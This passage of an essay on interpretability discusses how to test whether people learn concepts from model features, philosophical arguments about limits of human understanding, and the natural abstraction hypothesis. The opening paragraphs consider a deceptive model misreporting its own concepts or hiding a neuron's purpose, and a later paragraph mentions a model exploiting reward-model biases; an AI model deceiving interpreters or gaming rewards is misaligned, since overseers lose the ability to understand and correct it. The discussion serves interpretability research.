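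The most serious objection is that the model being examined is also the teacher, so a deceptive model could teach a harmless but false account of one of its concepts. In mid-2025, Kim and colleagues thought most advanced models were cooperative enough for this to be a good time to start, but they recommended other methods for high-stakes safety work. They also suggested that researchers could change a model's activations while it explains itself and look for explanations that conflict with the effects, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery.

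Their way of measuring learning gives some protection against a misleading teacher. They define a concept as a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, or an input and the model's output $y$, and returns a value $c$. After the conversation, the person guesses the value for new cases, and the score depends on how often the guess $\hat{c}$ matches $c = f(x, y)$. Their examples include "the machine would say this answer is high-quality" and "neuron 1383 fires".

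In the first example, $c$ comes from the model's own statement, so a model that consistently misreports its judgements could teach a false concept and then confirm it in the test. In the second, researchers read $c$ from the activations, so a false explanation would produce wrong predictions even if the conversation was convincing. But the model could still explain neuron 1383 correctly and hide what it uses the neuron for.

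### A test with a pass mark

For the pump feature, anyone with access to the model can run a report through it and see whether the feature fires. This makes it possible to test mechanics on what they have learned, in five steps:

1. The researcher collects 100 new reports on which the feature fires and 100 on which it doesn't. Since it fires on one report in 50, she has to search through about 5,000. She divides them at random into two sets of 100, with 50 of each kind.
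2. She takes the best familiar label, "vibration or noise at low load", and records which of the new reports it gets wrong.
3. The mechanics see a few sorted reports, so that they know what to predict, and then make predictions for the first set.
4. They have their lessons, which might be more sorted reports, pairs of reports that differ in one detail, or a conversation with a model.
5. They make predictions for the second set. To pass, they must do better than they did on the first set and better than the familiar label does on the second, by more than luck would explain.

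Suppose the familiar label gets 66 reports right in each set, and one mechanic gets the following results.

| Who predicts | Right answers out of 100 | Right answers on the 34 reports that the familiar label gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone guessing | 50 on average | 17 on average |
| The familiar label | 66 | 0 |
| The mechanic before the lessons | 61 | 14 |
| The mechanic after the lessons | 82 | 24 |

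After the lessons, the mechanic is right on 24 reports that the label gets wrong, and wrong on 8 that the label gets right. If the mechanic were no better than the label, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 0.4% of the time. The rise from 61 to 82 is also unlikely to be due to chance, so the mechanic passes.

A before-and-after comparison would not be enough, because a mechanic who went from 50 to 66 might have learned only to look for vibration and noise. The comparison with the familiar label would reveal this. If the mechanic had scored 82 before the lessons, the concept was never superhuman, and the labelling model had just failed to name something that mechanics know. The researcher could then ask the mechanic what the reports have in common.

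The last column matters most when the familiar label is nearly right. The corrosion label in the earlier example was right on about 99% of reports from the usual source. In a test of 100 random reports from that source, the label would get only about one wrong, so nobody could show that they had learned something better. The researcher would need a test made up mostly of reports on which the label and the feature disagree, and would have to search for them at places such as desalination plants.

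To control for priming, a second group of mechanics could get lessons of the same length in which the reports are sorted by the familiar label. If they also reached 82, the improvement probably came mostly from reading more carefully, not from learning the feature's concept. Repeating the test some weeks later would show whether the learning lasted.

The AlphaZero study meets half of this standard. The grandmasters improved, but nobody compared them with players who had learned a familiar near-match, such as "look for a quiet move that gives up material later". The study also tested whether the grandmasters could find AlphaZero's move, which a player can sometimes do by calculation without having the concept. A player might also recognise the concept in a position and still choose the wrong move. Kim and colleagues would use results of this kind, such as a player's rating, only when researchers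 can't read the concept's value directly. When researchers can read it, asking a person to predict the value is a closer test of whether they have understood the feature.

Passing this test would not show that the feature detects anything important about pumps, since a mechanic could also learn to recognise one inspector's phrasing. The researcher still needs to check the feature against records of which pumps failed. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because such checks are easier there than in frontier science or medicine, where it may take years to find out whether a new distinction is useful.

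The test is also hard to scale. Testing 13 concepts required four of the best chess players in the world, while automated labelling covers millions of features. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human learners while a method is under development. In the chess study, all 13 concepts had already passed the test with the network student, yet the grandmasters improved on only eight. With four puzzles per concept, some of the five failures may have been due to chance. But the network student was an earlier version of its own teacher and could go through the same examples 50 times, so it may well have been easier to teach than a person. Substitutes are therefore better for discarding bad lessons than for showing that people can learn from the rest.

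A human learner may also fail because the lessons were too short, the examples were badly chosen, or the learner was too attached to the rules of the field. The researcher can change each of these and test again with fresh reports. She would have little reason to suspect that people cannot learn the concept at all until many such attempts, with different learners and teachers, had failed.

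## Whether some concepts are beyond any person's understanding

If lesson after lesson on the pump feature fails, the researcher may conclude that people cannot understand its concept. "Cannot" could mean three different things here:

- **No account exists.** No finite description tells a reader which reports make the feature fire.
- **Nobody could hold the account in mind.** A correct description exists, but it is too long or too strange for a person to think with.
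- **Nobody could learn it in time.** People could come to understand the concept, but only after the company had replaced the model.

A neural network's weights are a finite account of every concept it has, so the claim that no account exists is literally false, though the weights are a very bad explanation. There may still be no account much shorter than the network.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an online essay, gives a reason to expect that some concepts are beyond any person's understanding. An astronomer can predict the Earth's position millions of years ahead without calculating every moment in between. Some systems, which ecologists call computationally irreducible, allow no such shortcut, and the only way to learn what they will do is to let them run. The essay argues that advanced AI systems will plausibly be like this, because they resemble ecosystems and brains in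 complexity. But a person can understand a good deal about a system without predicting everything it does. A commenter on the essay points out that nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. The essay also grants that a detailed causal understanding may be possible with enough time and computing power, so the worry is mostly about time.

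### Brains as universal computers

David Deutsch, a physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, thinks that people can understand anything that any other mind can. The argument in Deutsch (2019), *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, takes only a few lines:

1. All thinking is computation.
2. Any computer that can perform a universal set of elementary operations can emulate the computations of any other. (A universal set is a small collection of basic steps that together suffice for every computation.)
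3. The human brain is such a computer.
4. So people can think anything that an AI can, limited only by speed and memory.
5. Technology can remove any difference in speed and memory.

In the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, one critic objects that only a machine with infinite memory is universal, so a finite brain is limited in the theories it can entertain. Another participant replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it, which seems right, since they have done so with pencil and paper for centuries.

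A harder objection to answer is that emulating a computation is different from understanding it. Suppose the pump model has 10 billion weights and needs about one multiplication per weight to process a token. A person who did one multiplication every ten seconds, day and night, would need about 3,200 years for a single token. A computer removes the delay, but the researcher already had a computer that runs the model. She can find out whether the feature fires on any report and still not know what the reports it fires on have in common. Similarly, one critic in the discussion says he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic in kindergarten, with no idea why he was doing it.

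Deutsch makes a separate argument about understanding in *The Beginning of Infinity*, which the discussion quotes at length. The astronomer Martin Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality are beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that computers can remove the obstacle if it is only speed or memory. If it is anything else, he considers Rees's claim tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural, because it implies that part of the world is not explicable. He says that accepting a realm only superhumans can explain is no better than keeping the myth of Persephone.

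This argument assumes that anything people can't explain has no explanation. But chimpanzees can't explain electrons, and electrons are not supernatural. Deutsch would answer that humans, unlike chimpanzees, have made a jump to universality and can explain whatever is explicable. That is the claim in dispute, though, and people are badly placed to check it because any counterexample would be a thought no person could have. The comparison with Persephone is also misleading. If the pump feature predicts which pumps will fail, the researcher has good evidence that there is something to explain before anyone can explain it.

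Even if Deutsch is right, his argument doesn't show that anyone will learn a given concept in time. He acknowledges this in Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, where he excludes programs that would take too long to run and notes that he and Patel will probably both be dead in a hundred years. He also mentions a friend who would like to speak Mandarin and whose brain doesn't prevent it, but who will never want it enough to go through the process. Universality is also consistent with a mechanic who could learn the pump concept in eight years but never does.

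Deutsch expects the technology that speeds up AI to speed up human thought too. This would help people judge explanations if the improvements reached them as soon as new models appeared, but people judging explanations this year have to do it without such improvements.

### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi model their principle on Deutsch's view. Its strong form holds that people can understand whatever matters to how an intelligence behaves, as long as the intelligence's implicit knowledge belongs to a particular "explanatory complexity class". Such a class would be a group of intelligences that can understand and explain one another, much as universal computers can simulate one another. The weak form claims this only for most of the behaviour that matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it very important to interpretability whether the weak form is true, and think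 researchers should consider changing direction if someone refutes it. They acknowledge that they don't argue for either form, and they leave the definitions to future work.

The missing definitions make the principle hard to test. The strong form is true by definition if the class contains only minds that people can understand, but it is a bold empirical claim if the class contains every AI system that outperforms people. The weak form depends on how one measures "most", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest variance explained as one possibility. The invented medical model shows that this measure can mislead, because a property with only 2% of the variance decided every biopsy.

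Interpretability research may also need the principle less than Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest. Explaining an entire model does require it, almost by definition. But the auditors who discovered that a model was exploiting reward-model biases needed only the concepts involved in that behaviour, which people already had. The same audit could succeed on a model with many concepts that people cannot understand, although the auditors could not then rule out that some of those concepts also influenced the behaviour.

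Ayonrinde and Jaburi name the human limits that make the principle doubtful. Compared with future AI systems, people have little memory and processing power, think slowly, and may lack attention. They answer that people could still understand these systems "given sufficient time", with concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. Even the strong form of the principle doesn't specify how long this would take.

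### Minds that are closed to a theory

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn (1989) argues that human understanding has limits. He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property. He supposes that monkeys are closed to the property of being an electron. He also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never form the idea of an atom, so it could never explain anything that depends on atoms. It might still notice that there was something to explain and remain permanently baffled. Closure does not make a property supernatural, because an explanation exists and another kind of mind could grasp it. Vlerick (2014) stresses that defenders of closure mean that people cannot know some things in principle, which is a stronger claim than the widely accepted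 one that some things will stay unknown.

These examples show only that closure is possible. McGinn's main example of actual closure in people is the property of the brain that explains consciousness. He argues that introspection cannot reveal this property, because it shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. He adds an argument about bats, which perceive by echo:

1. If people grasped how brains produce experience, they could understand how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences.
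2. To understand that theory, they would need the concept of those experiences.
3. Nobody can form the concept of an experience without having that kind of experience.
4. People have no such experience, so they cannot grasp the theory.

Whatever its merits for consciousness, this argument doesn't apply to the pump feature. The researcher wants a way of sorting reports, and a mechanic can learn to sort them without sharing any experience with the model, just as a colour-blind electrician can sort wires correctly with a meter. McGinn's more general point still applies. Humans must form concepts by some principles, and there's no guarantee that these principles cover everything a network might learn to detect.

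Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, reply that McGinn conflates two kinds of closure. In representational closure, people can't develop an accurate theory of some part of the world. In imaginative closure, they have the theory but can't grasp it intuitively. For example, mathematicians can count the edges and faces of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, and describe its symmetries, but they probably can't picture it as they can a cube. Vlerick and Boudry, in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, had already objected that McGinn's arguments for representational closure only concern the difficulty of grasping an answer. Physicists also find quantum mechanics bewildering, yet its predictions are extremely accurate.

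People can hardly be representationally closed to a concept in a network they have a copy of, because the network already represents the concept accurately and researchers can run it, probe it and measure its effects. So if people are closed to the pump concept, the closure must be imaginative, meaning they could not hold the account in mind.

Boudry and colleagues also respond to imaginative closure, saying that McGinn and his allies consider only a single unaided brain. People can't see ultraviolet light, but they build instruments that translate it into something they can see. They also think with writing, mathematics, computers and one another. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, yet physicists understand it collectively. Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who declares something a permanent mystery should show that no combination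 of such aids would bring people closer to a solution.

That is a fair demand to make of someone who claims permanent closure, and probably nobody can meet it. But it doesn't help the researcher much, because she needs some combination of aids that works on her feature. Boudry and colleagues think a limit is more likely to feel like a gradual slowdown than a wall. They cite the physicist Max Planck, who expected each advance in science to make the next one harder. With such a slowdown, many concepts could remain unlearned even if all of them were learnable in principle.

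### Whether an untranslatable concept makes sense

Donald Davidson attacked the idea of an alien concept more directly. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) identifies a scheme of concepts with a language, or with a set of languages that translate into one another, so people with a radically different scheme would speak a language that we couldn't translate. Davidson argued that we can't explain what makes their noises a language by saying that their sentences are mostly true, because we have no grasp of truth that is independent of translation. For example, an English speaker who says that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white has translated it. On this view, "true but untranslatable" has no clear content.

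Davidson also doubted that partial differences between schemes are clear. To interpret other people, we have to assume that they agree with us about most things. When they then say something odd, we can credit them with either a different concept or a false belief, and nothing forces us to choose one over the other. The corrosion feature poses the same problem. The researcher can say that the model has a narrower concept than corrosion, or that it has our concept and is wrong about half of the reports from desalination plants. Which description is better may depend on what else she wants to explain. If the cases where the feature fires are the ones where pumps later fail, the narrower concept will look more sensible.

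In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel replies by imagining people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They could not understand general relativity, and a philosopher among them who reasoned like Davidson would wrongly conclude that talk of truths beyond their understanding makes no sense. Other minds might likewise understand things that we cannot. The reply shows that one group's inability to translate something does not prove that there is nothing to translate.

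Davidson's argument is also weaker for networks than for strangers with an unknown language. An interpreter has little evidence beyond what the strangers say and do, whereas the researcher can locate the pump feature, remove it and check its predictions against later failures, all without translating it. Davidson could still insist that, until someone translates it, she has found a useful pattern and has no grounds for calling it a concept. Accepting this wouldn't help her, because the pattern would influence which pumps the company replaces, regardless of what she called it.

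More recently, Matti Eklund's *Alien Structure* (2024) explores the possibility of languages whose sentences have a structure unlike any of ours, perhaps without anything that works like a name or an adjective. This matters for the proposal to teach people machine concepts through new words, because an invented word has to fit into an English sentence. A feature that is on or off for each report works much like an adjective. If a network represented things in a form that no adjective could express, researchers might find many features and invent a word for each without capturing that form. So far this is only a possibility, though the part of activations that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct is a natural place to look for such a form.

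People may be able to learn every fact about the pumps even if they can't represent those facts in the form the model uses. *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* (Vlerick, 2017) distinguishes the claim that people can't represent some aspect of the world from the weaker claim that they can't use some ways of representing it. Alien scientists might write physics that we couldn't read, even though we can describe the same particles perfectly well. Similarly, mechanics might identify the failing pumps by their own methods. Their methods would be enough for learning about the pumps but not for explaining the model, since a faithful explanation has to match the steps the model takes.

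Whether a language is translatable in Davidson's sense doesn't depend on how long the translation is or how quickly it can be done. A language that took 300 years to translate would qualify, even though nobody alive today would live to read the translation.

### An account of 30 million lines

A concept could be too large for anyone to understand, even if every part of its explanation is clear. Chris Olah has suggested that it might be possible to turn a neural network back into code that people can read. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger reports Olah's view that this code might be gigantic, like the entire Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system), but would still be understandable and faithful to the model. Olah contrasts this with methods that only approximate what a network does in particular cases. He thinks turning networks into code could succeed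 if people put in enough effort, for example by inspecting every neuron.

If a model's account has 30 million lines and a careful reader understands 200 lines an hour, understanding the whole account would take 150,000 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, the time depends on the number of readers as follows.

| Readers | Lines for each reader | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000,000 | 75 years |
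| 15 | 2,000,000 | 5 years |
| 150 | 200,000 | 6 months |
| 1,500 | 20,000 | 2.5 weeks |

Someone reading five times as fast would still need 15 years to read the account alone, and by the end would have forgotten most of the beginning. So no one could hold the whole account in mind, even though a person could understand each line.

A large team could read it in months, as Boudry and colleagues would expect, but the table leaves out the time readers would need to talk to each other. Suppose the account has 1,000 parts of 30,000 lines each. If each part interacts with 10 others, there are 5,000 interactions, and if every part interacts with every other, there are 499,500. At two hours each, the first case adds 10,000 hours to the reading and the second adds 999,000, more than six times the reading time. Programmers can maintain the Linux kernel without anyone knowing all of it partly because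 they designed its parts to depend on each other in limited ways. Nobody designs a network's parts to limit these dependencies, and training doesn't directly reward limiting them.

Deutsch would object to measuring understanding by the length of an account. In *The Fabric of Reality*, he points out that nobody could memorise all the observations of the planets, yet many astronomers understand planetary motion as well as anyone, because one fairly simple theory covers all of it. On this view, an account with 30 million lines may be a sign that its writers lack the right concept, which might reduce a million lines to a page. This is plausible for some of a model's abilities. Thousands of special cases of arithmetic, for instance, might turn out to follow one procedure. But a language model also stores the spelling of names, the dates of battles and the plots of novels, and no short theory covers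 these.

The best theory might also come too late. Suppose the company replaces its model every six months and each new model needs a new account of 30 million lines. A team of 150 would finish reading each account on the day the next model was released. If each account were twice as long as the last, the fifth model, released two years after the first, would need 2,400 readers. But if the length stayed the same and 90% of each account carried over unchanged, only 3 million lines would be new, and 15 readers could finish them in six months.

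A researcher responsible for a single decision could read less. If 20,000 lines determine whether the model recommends replacing a pump, she can read them in 100 hours, or two and a half weeks. She would have to be confident that nothing important lies in the other 29,980,000 lines, which she can partly check by changing them and seeing whether the recommendation changes. She would also have to repeat the work for the next model, unless it used the same concepts. Whether 15 readers or 2,400 would be enough therefore depends largely on how many concepts successive models share with each other and with people.

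## Whether more capable models will share human concepts

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Hubinger warns is his interpretation of what Olah believes, describes a curve Olah drew of how easy models are to interpret as they get stronger. Very simple models are easy to interpret. A linear regression, for example, has one readable coefficient per input. Somewhat stronger models are hard to interpret because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused ones. As models approach human level, their concepts become crisper and interpretation gets easier. Beyond human level, Olah expected concepts to stay crisp but become alien, making interpretation harder again.

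Olah had some evidence for the rise in interpretability, since the image classifier InceptionV1 was more interpretable than the less advanced AlexNet. The later fall was a hypothesis. A drop in label scores from one model to the next would not be enough to confirm it, because familiar labels fit confused concepts and crisp but unfamiliar ones about equally badly.

The curve also treats ability as a single quantity. A model can be better than any mechanic at spotting failing pumps but much worse at judging whether an inspector is lying, so its concepts may belong on different parts of the curve.

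A model can match human ability without sharing human concepts. Suppose 100 of a company's pumps are going to fail. A mechanic identifies 80 of them by the sound of the bearings, and a model identifies 80 from the way reports describe past repairs. If the two methods succeed independently, they have 64 pumps in common, and each finds 16 that the other misses. Because concepts can differ in many ways, a model could go from below human level to above it without ever having the concepts people use. One counterargument is that the range of possible concepts narrows as ability grows, since finding all 100 pumps requires understanding both the bearings and the repairs.

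### Information that matters far away

John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, defends a general version of this answer called the natural abstraction hypothesis. A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that many different minds would arrive at because it carries what matters elsewhere. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

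1. Many kinds of minds that evolution, training or some other selection pressure has shaped converge on roughly the same abstractions.
2. People mostly use these abstractions too.
3. The abstractions mostly come from information that is relevant at a distance.

Wentworth gives the example of a water bottle, which contains about a mole of particles, or $6 \times 10^{23}$. Someone who wants to pick it up needs six numbers for its position and orientation, and a few more for the lid. Almost everything else about the particles has no effect on anything across the room. Wentworth's telephone theorem applies to worlds like ours, in which things directly affect only their neighbours. Over long distances, only information that passes along almost perfectly intact stays relevant, because noise wipes out the rest.

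A gas that has settled in a closed box is the most hopeful case for shared concepts. Collisions soon scramble the details of individual molecules, so a mind that can't track every molecule can't predict much more than someone with a thermometer can. A slightly more capable mind would find no slightly better concept than temperature. If the concepts that matter for pumps were like this, a successor model would use the ones that mechanics already have. But a failing pump bearing is much messier than a gas, and nobody has shown that there is a similar limit on how well it can be described.

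Wentworth's evidence that everyday concepts might be natural is that babies can learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. There are $2^{20}$ possible pictures, about a million, with just 20 black-or-white pixels, and a learner who thought every way of sorting them equally likely would have to see a label for each one. Babies manage with far larger pictures, so they must start out favouring certain kinds of concepts. But their speed could come from similarities between human brains rather than from how the world is structured, in which case it would be weak evidence about neural networks.

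Wentworth acknowledges that the mathematics doesn't yet address which kinds of minds would converge on the same concepts. Good performance doesn't guarantee convergence, because a system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt only at the output, and still act perfectly while its internal activity looked like noise. Wentworth expects the similarity to come from selection for solutions that still work when the data or the system's parameters change a little. Another limitation is that the telephone theorem describes which information survives in the limit as distance grows, so it doesn't establish how much survives between the parts of a pump, which are finite in number and a few centimetres apart.

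### A thousand flips of a coin

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result that applies to as few as two observations and allows for approximation. A latent is a quantity that a mind doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. Let $X_1$ be the first 500 results and $X_2$ the other 500. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

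$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda], \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

The equation on the left, called mediation, means that the two halves are independent once you know $\Lambda$, so seeing one gives you no more information about the other. The equation on the right, called redundancy, means that either half is enough to work out $\Lambda$. $H$ measures the uncertainty that remains about $\Lambda$ after you have seen one half.

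The coin's bias does well on both. Someone who doesn't know the bias learns a lot from the first half, since 300 heads there suggest about 300 in the second. Someone who already knows that the bias is 0.6 expects 300 anyway and learns nothing. Either half also reveals the bias to within about 0.02, because the standard error of an estimate from 500 flips is at most

$$\sqrt{0.25/500} \approx 0.022$$

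where 0.25 is the largest variance that a single flip can have. Other summaries of the same flips fail at least one condition.

| Summary | Are the halves independent, given the summary? | Can you recover it from either half? |
|---|---|---|
| The bias | Yes | Yes, to within about 0.02 |
| Whether the bias is above 0.5 | No | Yes, unless the bias is close to 0.5 |
| The full record of the first half | Yes | No, because the second half doesn't contain it |
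| The total number of heads | No | Only roughly |

The second row comes from an online discussion, *\$500 Bounty Problem*. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, someone who knows only that the coin favours heads expects 375 heads in the second half. After seeing 300 heads in the first half, she expects about 300 in the second. She learned something from the first half that the summary left out, so the halves are not independent given the summary.

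The total number of heads fails because, once it is known, the two halves of the flips depend on each other. If the total is 600 and the first half has 310 heads, the second half must have exactly 290. A commenter on an earlier post, *Natural Latents*, explains this with dice.

Satisfying one of the two conditions more closely can also make the other harder to satisfy. No finite number of flips reveals the bias exactly, so a summary that can be determined from either half has to be rounded, for example to the nearest 0.1. The halves then share a little information that the rounded summary leaves out. An earlier version of redundancy was easier to satisfy because it required only that all the parts but one give nearly the same information as all of them, just as 999 rolls of a biased die give nearly the same information as 1,000. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a procedure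 that finds an approximate natural latent close to the best available, so if the result is poor, researchers can rule out a much better one.

Now suppose a person and a model watch the same flips and make the same predictions, each using a latent that makes the two halves independent. If the person's latent is natural, the model's latent determines it:

1. Given the model's latent, the halves are independent, so any information they share must be contained in that latent.
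2. Anyone can work out the person's latent from either half, so it is information that the halves share.
3. The model's latent therefore contains enough information to work out the person's.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents carry this guarantee. The model could use the full record of the first half as its latent, since the halves are trivially independent given that record. If a person's latent can be computed from any latent the model might use, it must therefore be computable from the first half alone and, by the same reasoning, from the second half alone. In the approximate version, the model's latent leaves only a little uncertainty about the person's.

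The result assumes that both minds divide their observations into the same parts. This is easy with coin flips, but a model that reads inspection reports and a mechanic who listens to pumps have no obvious division in common. A contributor to the discussion of *Natural Latents* expects most of the division to come from space and time, since any mind's sensors are in particular places at particular times. Natural latents also don't always exist, and a reviewer in the same discussion calls it an open question which environments and minds give rise to many of them.

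### Which way the overlap runs

Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee covers finding a person's natural concept inside the model, but not finding the model's concepts among those that people have. Suppose the model tracks a coin's exact bias, while people only ask whether it favours heads. Knowing the bias is enough to answer their question, but knowing that the coin favours heads isn't enough to tell whether the bias is 0.6 or 0.9.

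The general claim that minds converge can obscure the difference between a model having every human concept and having only human concepts. Suppose people have 10,000 concepts. A model that uses 3,000 of these and no others would be fully interpretable, although it lacks 70% of human concepts. If a model uses all 10,000 and 2,000 more, an explanation limited to human concepts would miss a sixth of the concepts it uses. Those 2,000 could determine the model's output in the cases that matter, just as the property that no doctor had noticed determined the result of every biopsy in the invented medical example.

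The two kinds of overlap are useful for different tasks. Getting a model to follow an instruction about bearings, or training a probe for corrosion, requires the model to have the relevant human concept. Judging an explanation of the model's decisions requires people to have, or be able to learn, the concepts behind those decisions.

One defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis, replying to the essay *Abstractions are not Natural*, holds that any environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, that a fully capable mind can use nearly all of them, and that a weaker mind typically uses only some. If successor models are more capable than people, this version of the hypothesis implies that they will have concepts people lack.

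A defender would also have to claim that people can learn the natural abstractions they don't yet have, because interpreters need human and model concepts to overlap. The same defender offers some support for this by noting that people adopted infrared and radio waves as useful concepts although they can't see them. But like the instruments that Boudry and colleagues describe, this example suggests only that people can learn such concepts eventually, not that they can do so before the next model arrives.

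Wentworth and Lorell's theorem could help if the model's concept is natural, because anyone who predicted the same observations using a suitable latent would then have enough information to work out that concept. But the theorem assumes that both sides make the same predictions about those observations, which is false where a model is superhuman. If the model can tell which pumps will fail and the mechanics can't, the theorem doesn't apply to whatever the model uses to tell. It would apply only once the mechanics had learned to predict failures as well as the model does, and the lessons were meant to teach them roughly that.

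### Senses, goals and a game with 36 pixels

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds themselves are similar. A system with a colour camera might have a concept of blue, while an otherwise identical system with a black-and-white camera doesn't. If defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis reply that the two have different senses, they have to add similar senses to the conditions for convergence. The essay argues for more conditions of this kind until the hypothesis risks claiming only that identical systems have identical concepts.

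The essay's best example is a game played on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. A player moves a cursor one pixel at a time and can flip the pixel under it. One system earns a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A system with unlimited memory could store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels without using the concept of a half. If training penalised long programs, the system would probably use "top half" and "bottom half" because these concepts make the program much shorter.

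Suppose a second system has the same board, senses and limits on length, but a different goal. It earns a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the inner four-by-four square. It would probably learn "rim" and "middle", which are of no use to the first system. The two goals require the same colour on 18 pixels and opposite colours on the other 18. So an interpreter who tried to predict the second system's finished board using only "top half" and "bottom half" would get half the pixels right, no better than guessing.

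| Part of the board | Pixels | Colour the first system wants | Colour the second system wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, top half | 8 | Black | Black |
| Middle, bottom half | 8 | White | Black |
| Rim, top half | 10 | Black | White |
| Rim, bottom half | 10 | White | White |

The defender accepts that similar goals push weak systems towards similar concepts, but argues that strong, general systems should converge even if their goals differ. Evidence that they don't would count heavily against the hypothesis. A strong system could in principle reason without natural abstractions, for instance by simulating everything at the level of quantum physics, but this would take exponential computation, so reasoning that is both efficient and correct has to use them.

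This makes the hypothesis testable, which is a point in its favour, but current systems may not be general enough to test it. It also means that a player that only plays the 36-pixel game is not a counterexample, because the game rewards so few skills. The reply is less convincing for AI systems that companies train for one narrow job, like the pump model, which might never need to become general.

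Another commenter on the essay proposes letting both systems play on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other's moves, so the first system would learn about rims and middles after all. People who interpret a model are in a similar position, because they would have no reason to learn its concepts if they weren't trying to predict it. But they may still learn them slowly. The essay mentions honeybees, which dance to tell other bees where to find food. People can now understand a description of the dance, but working out what it meant took years of study, even though a honeybee has a far simpler nervous system than ours.

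### Concepts that involve the thinker

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth tries to explain why Eliezer Yudkowsky expects much worse outcomes from AI than Wentworth does. Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects natural abstraction and expects advanced AI systems to think in fundamentally alien concepts, at least where it matters. Wentworth thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that this view is basically right.

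In the most extreme form of this view, no human concept translates faithfully into the system's own terms, so interpretability could find only weak correlations that fail in new situations. Wentworth thinks Yudkowsky actually expects a milder version, in which a faithful translation exists but is very long. Such a translation would have much the same effect on a human reader as the 30-million-line account.

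In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky makes a narrower claim. He thinks a superhuman system might well have recognisable thoughts about electrons, because it needs them to predict nature. He expects less overlap for concepts about possible actions, and much less for reflective concepts, which depend partly on facts about the thinker. For example, whether something is "easy to understand" depends on who is trying to understand it, and a system that never experiences effort may have no use for the idea. It might instead classify problems by how well each of seven methods works on them, or only distinguish what it can predict from what it can't.

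A model that predicts people may need to represent what they find easy or hard, but this would only help people find their own concepts in the model. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for "finds this difficult" on stories about students struggling with homework. The probe could work perfectly on students and still reveal nothing about how the model represents its own difficulties, because the model may use the human concept only for humans. Anyone who uses such probes to check whether a model is unsure of its answer should test them on cases where the model itself does badly.

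*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that concepts for things people perceive, such as dogs and chairs, are unlikely to become alien as models improve, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use. It argues that concepts in physics and mathematics are more likely to become alien. People have replaced their concepts of fundamental physics many times since the ancient Greeks, but have hardly changed their concept of a dog. It also raises a concern about specialised concepts, which people invent for a purpose, as they did "pawn" for chess. A system that takes up new activities will probably invent new concepts of this kind that nobody else has had a reason to invent.

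The sorting is plausible, but it rests on examples from human history, not on measurements of models. This essay also contains an argument against expecting alien concepts. New concepts take computing power to develop and may take more to use than familiar ones, just as working out where a cannonball will land takes more computation with quantum mechanics than with Newtonian mechanics. A system might therefore use familiar concepts whenever they are good enough. This argument weakens as computing power becomes more plentiful, and some advanced concepts save effort by turning many hard problems into instances of one that the system has already solved.

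### What today's models have in common

Similar structures in different networks provide some direct evidence of convergence. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger mentions that many image classifiers recognise dogs by detecting left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then combining the results. Wentworth and Lorell also cite the success of merging networks or grafting part of one onto another, which would probably fail if the networks represented the world in unrelated ways.

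Image classifiers trained on photographs also often rely on texture where people rely on shape, a difference that is hard to place on Olah's curve. It could be an early sign of different concepts, or confusion that training on video would remove. The difference would support Olah's forecast only if it grew as classifiers became better than people at recognising objects.

The broadest claim is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even when one model is trained on images and another on text. Researchers test this kind of claim by giving two models matching inputs, such as photographs and their captions, and comparing which inputs each model represents as similar.

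A common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one model with how similar the same pair is in another. A score of 1 means the two patterns match. But when activations contain many more numbers than there are test inputs, random activations place all the inputs about equally far apart, so two unrelated models can look alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested 204 pairs of vision and language models, with activations ranging in size from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number. Most of the apparent rise in CKA with capability disappeared once the researchers corrected for chance, and they attributed the apparent rise largely to the models' width and depth.

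After the correction, there was still evidence of agreement between models about close neighbours. The researchers found the same pattern with models trained on video. They therefore propose a narrower hypothesis, that capable models converge on which inputs are near each other.

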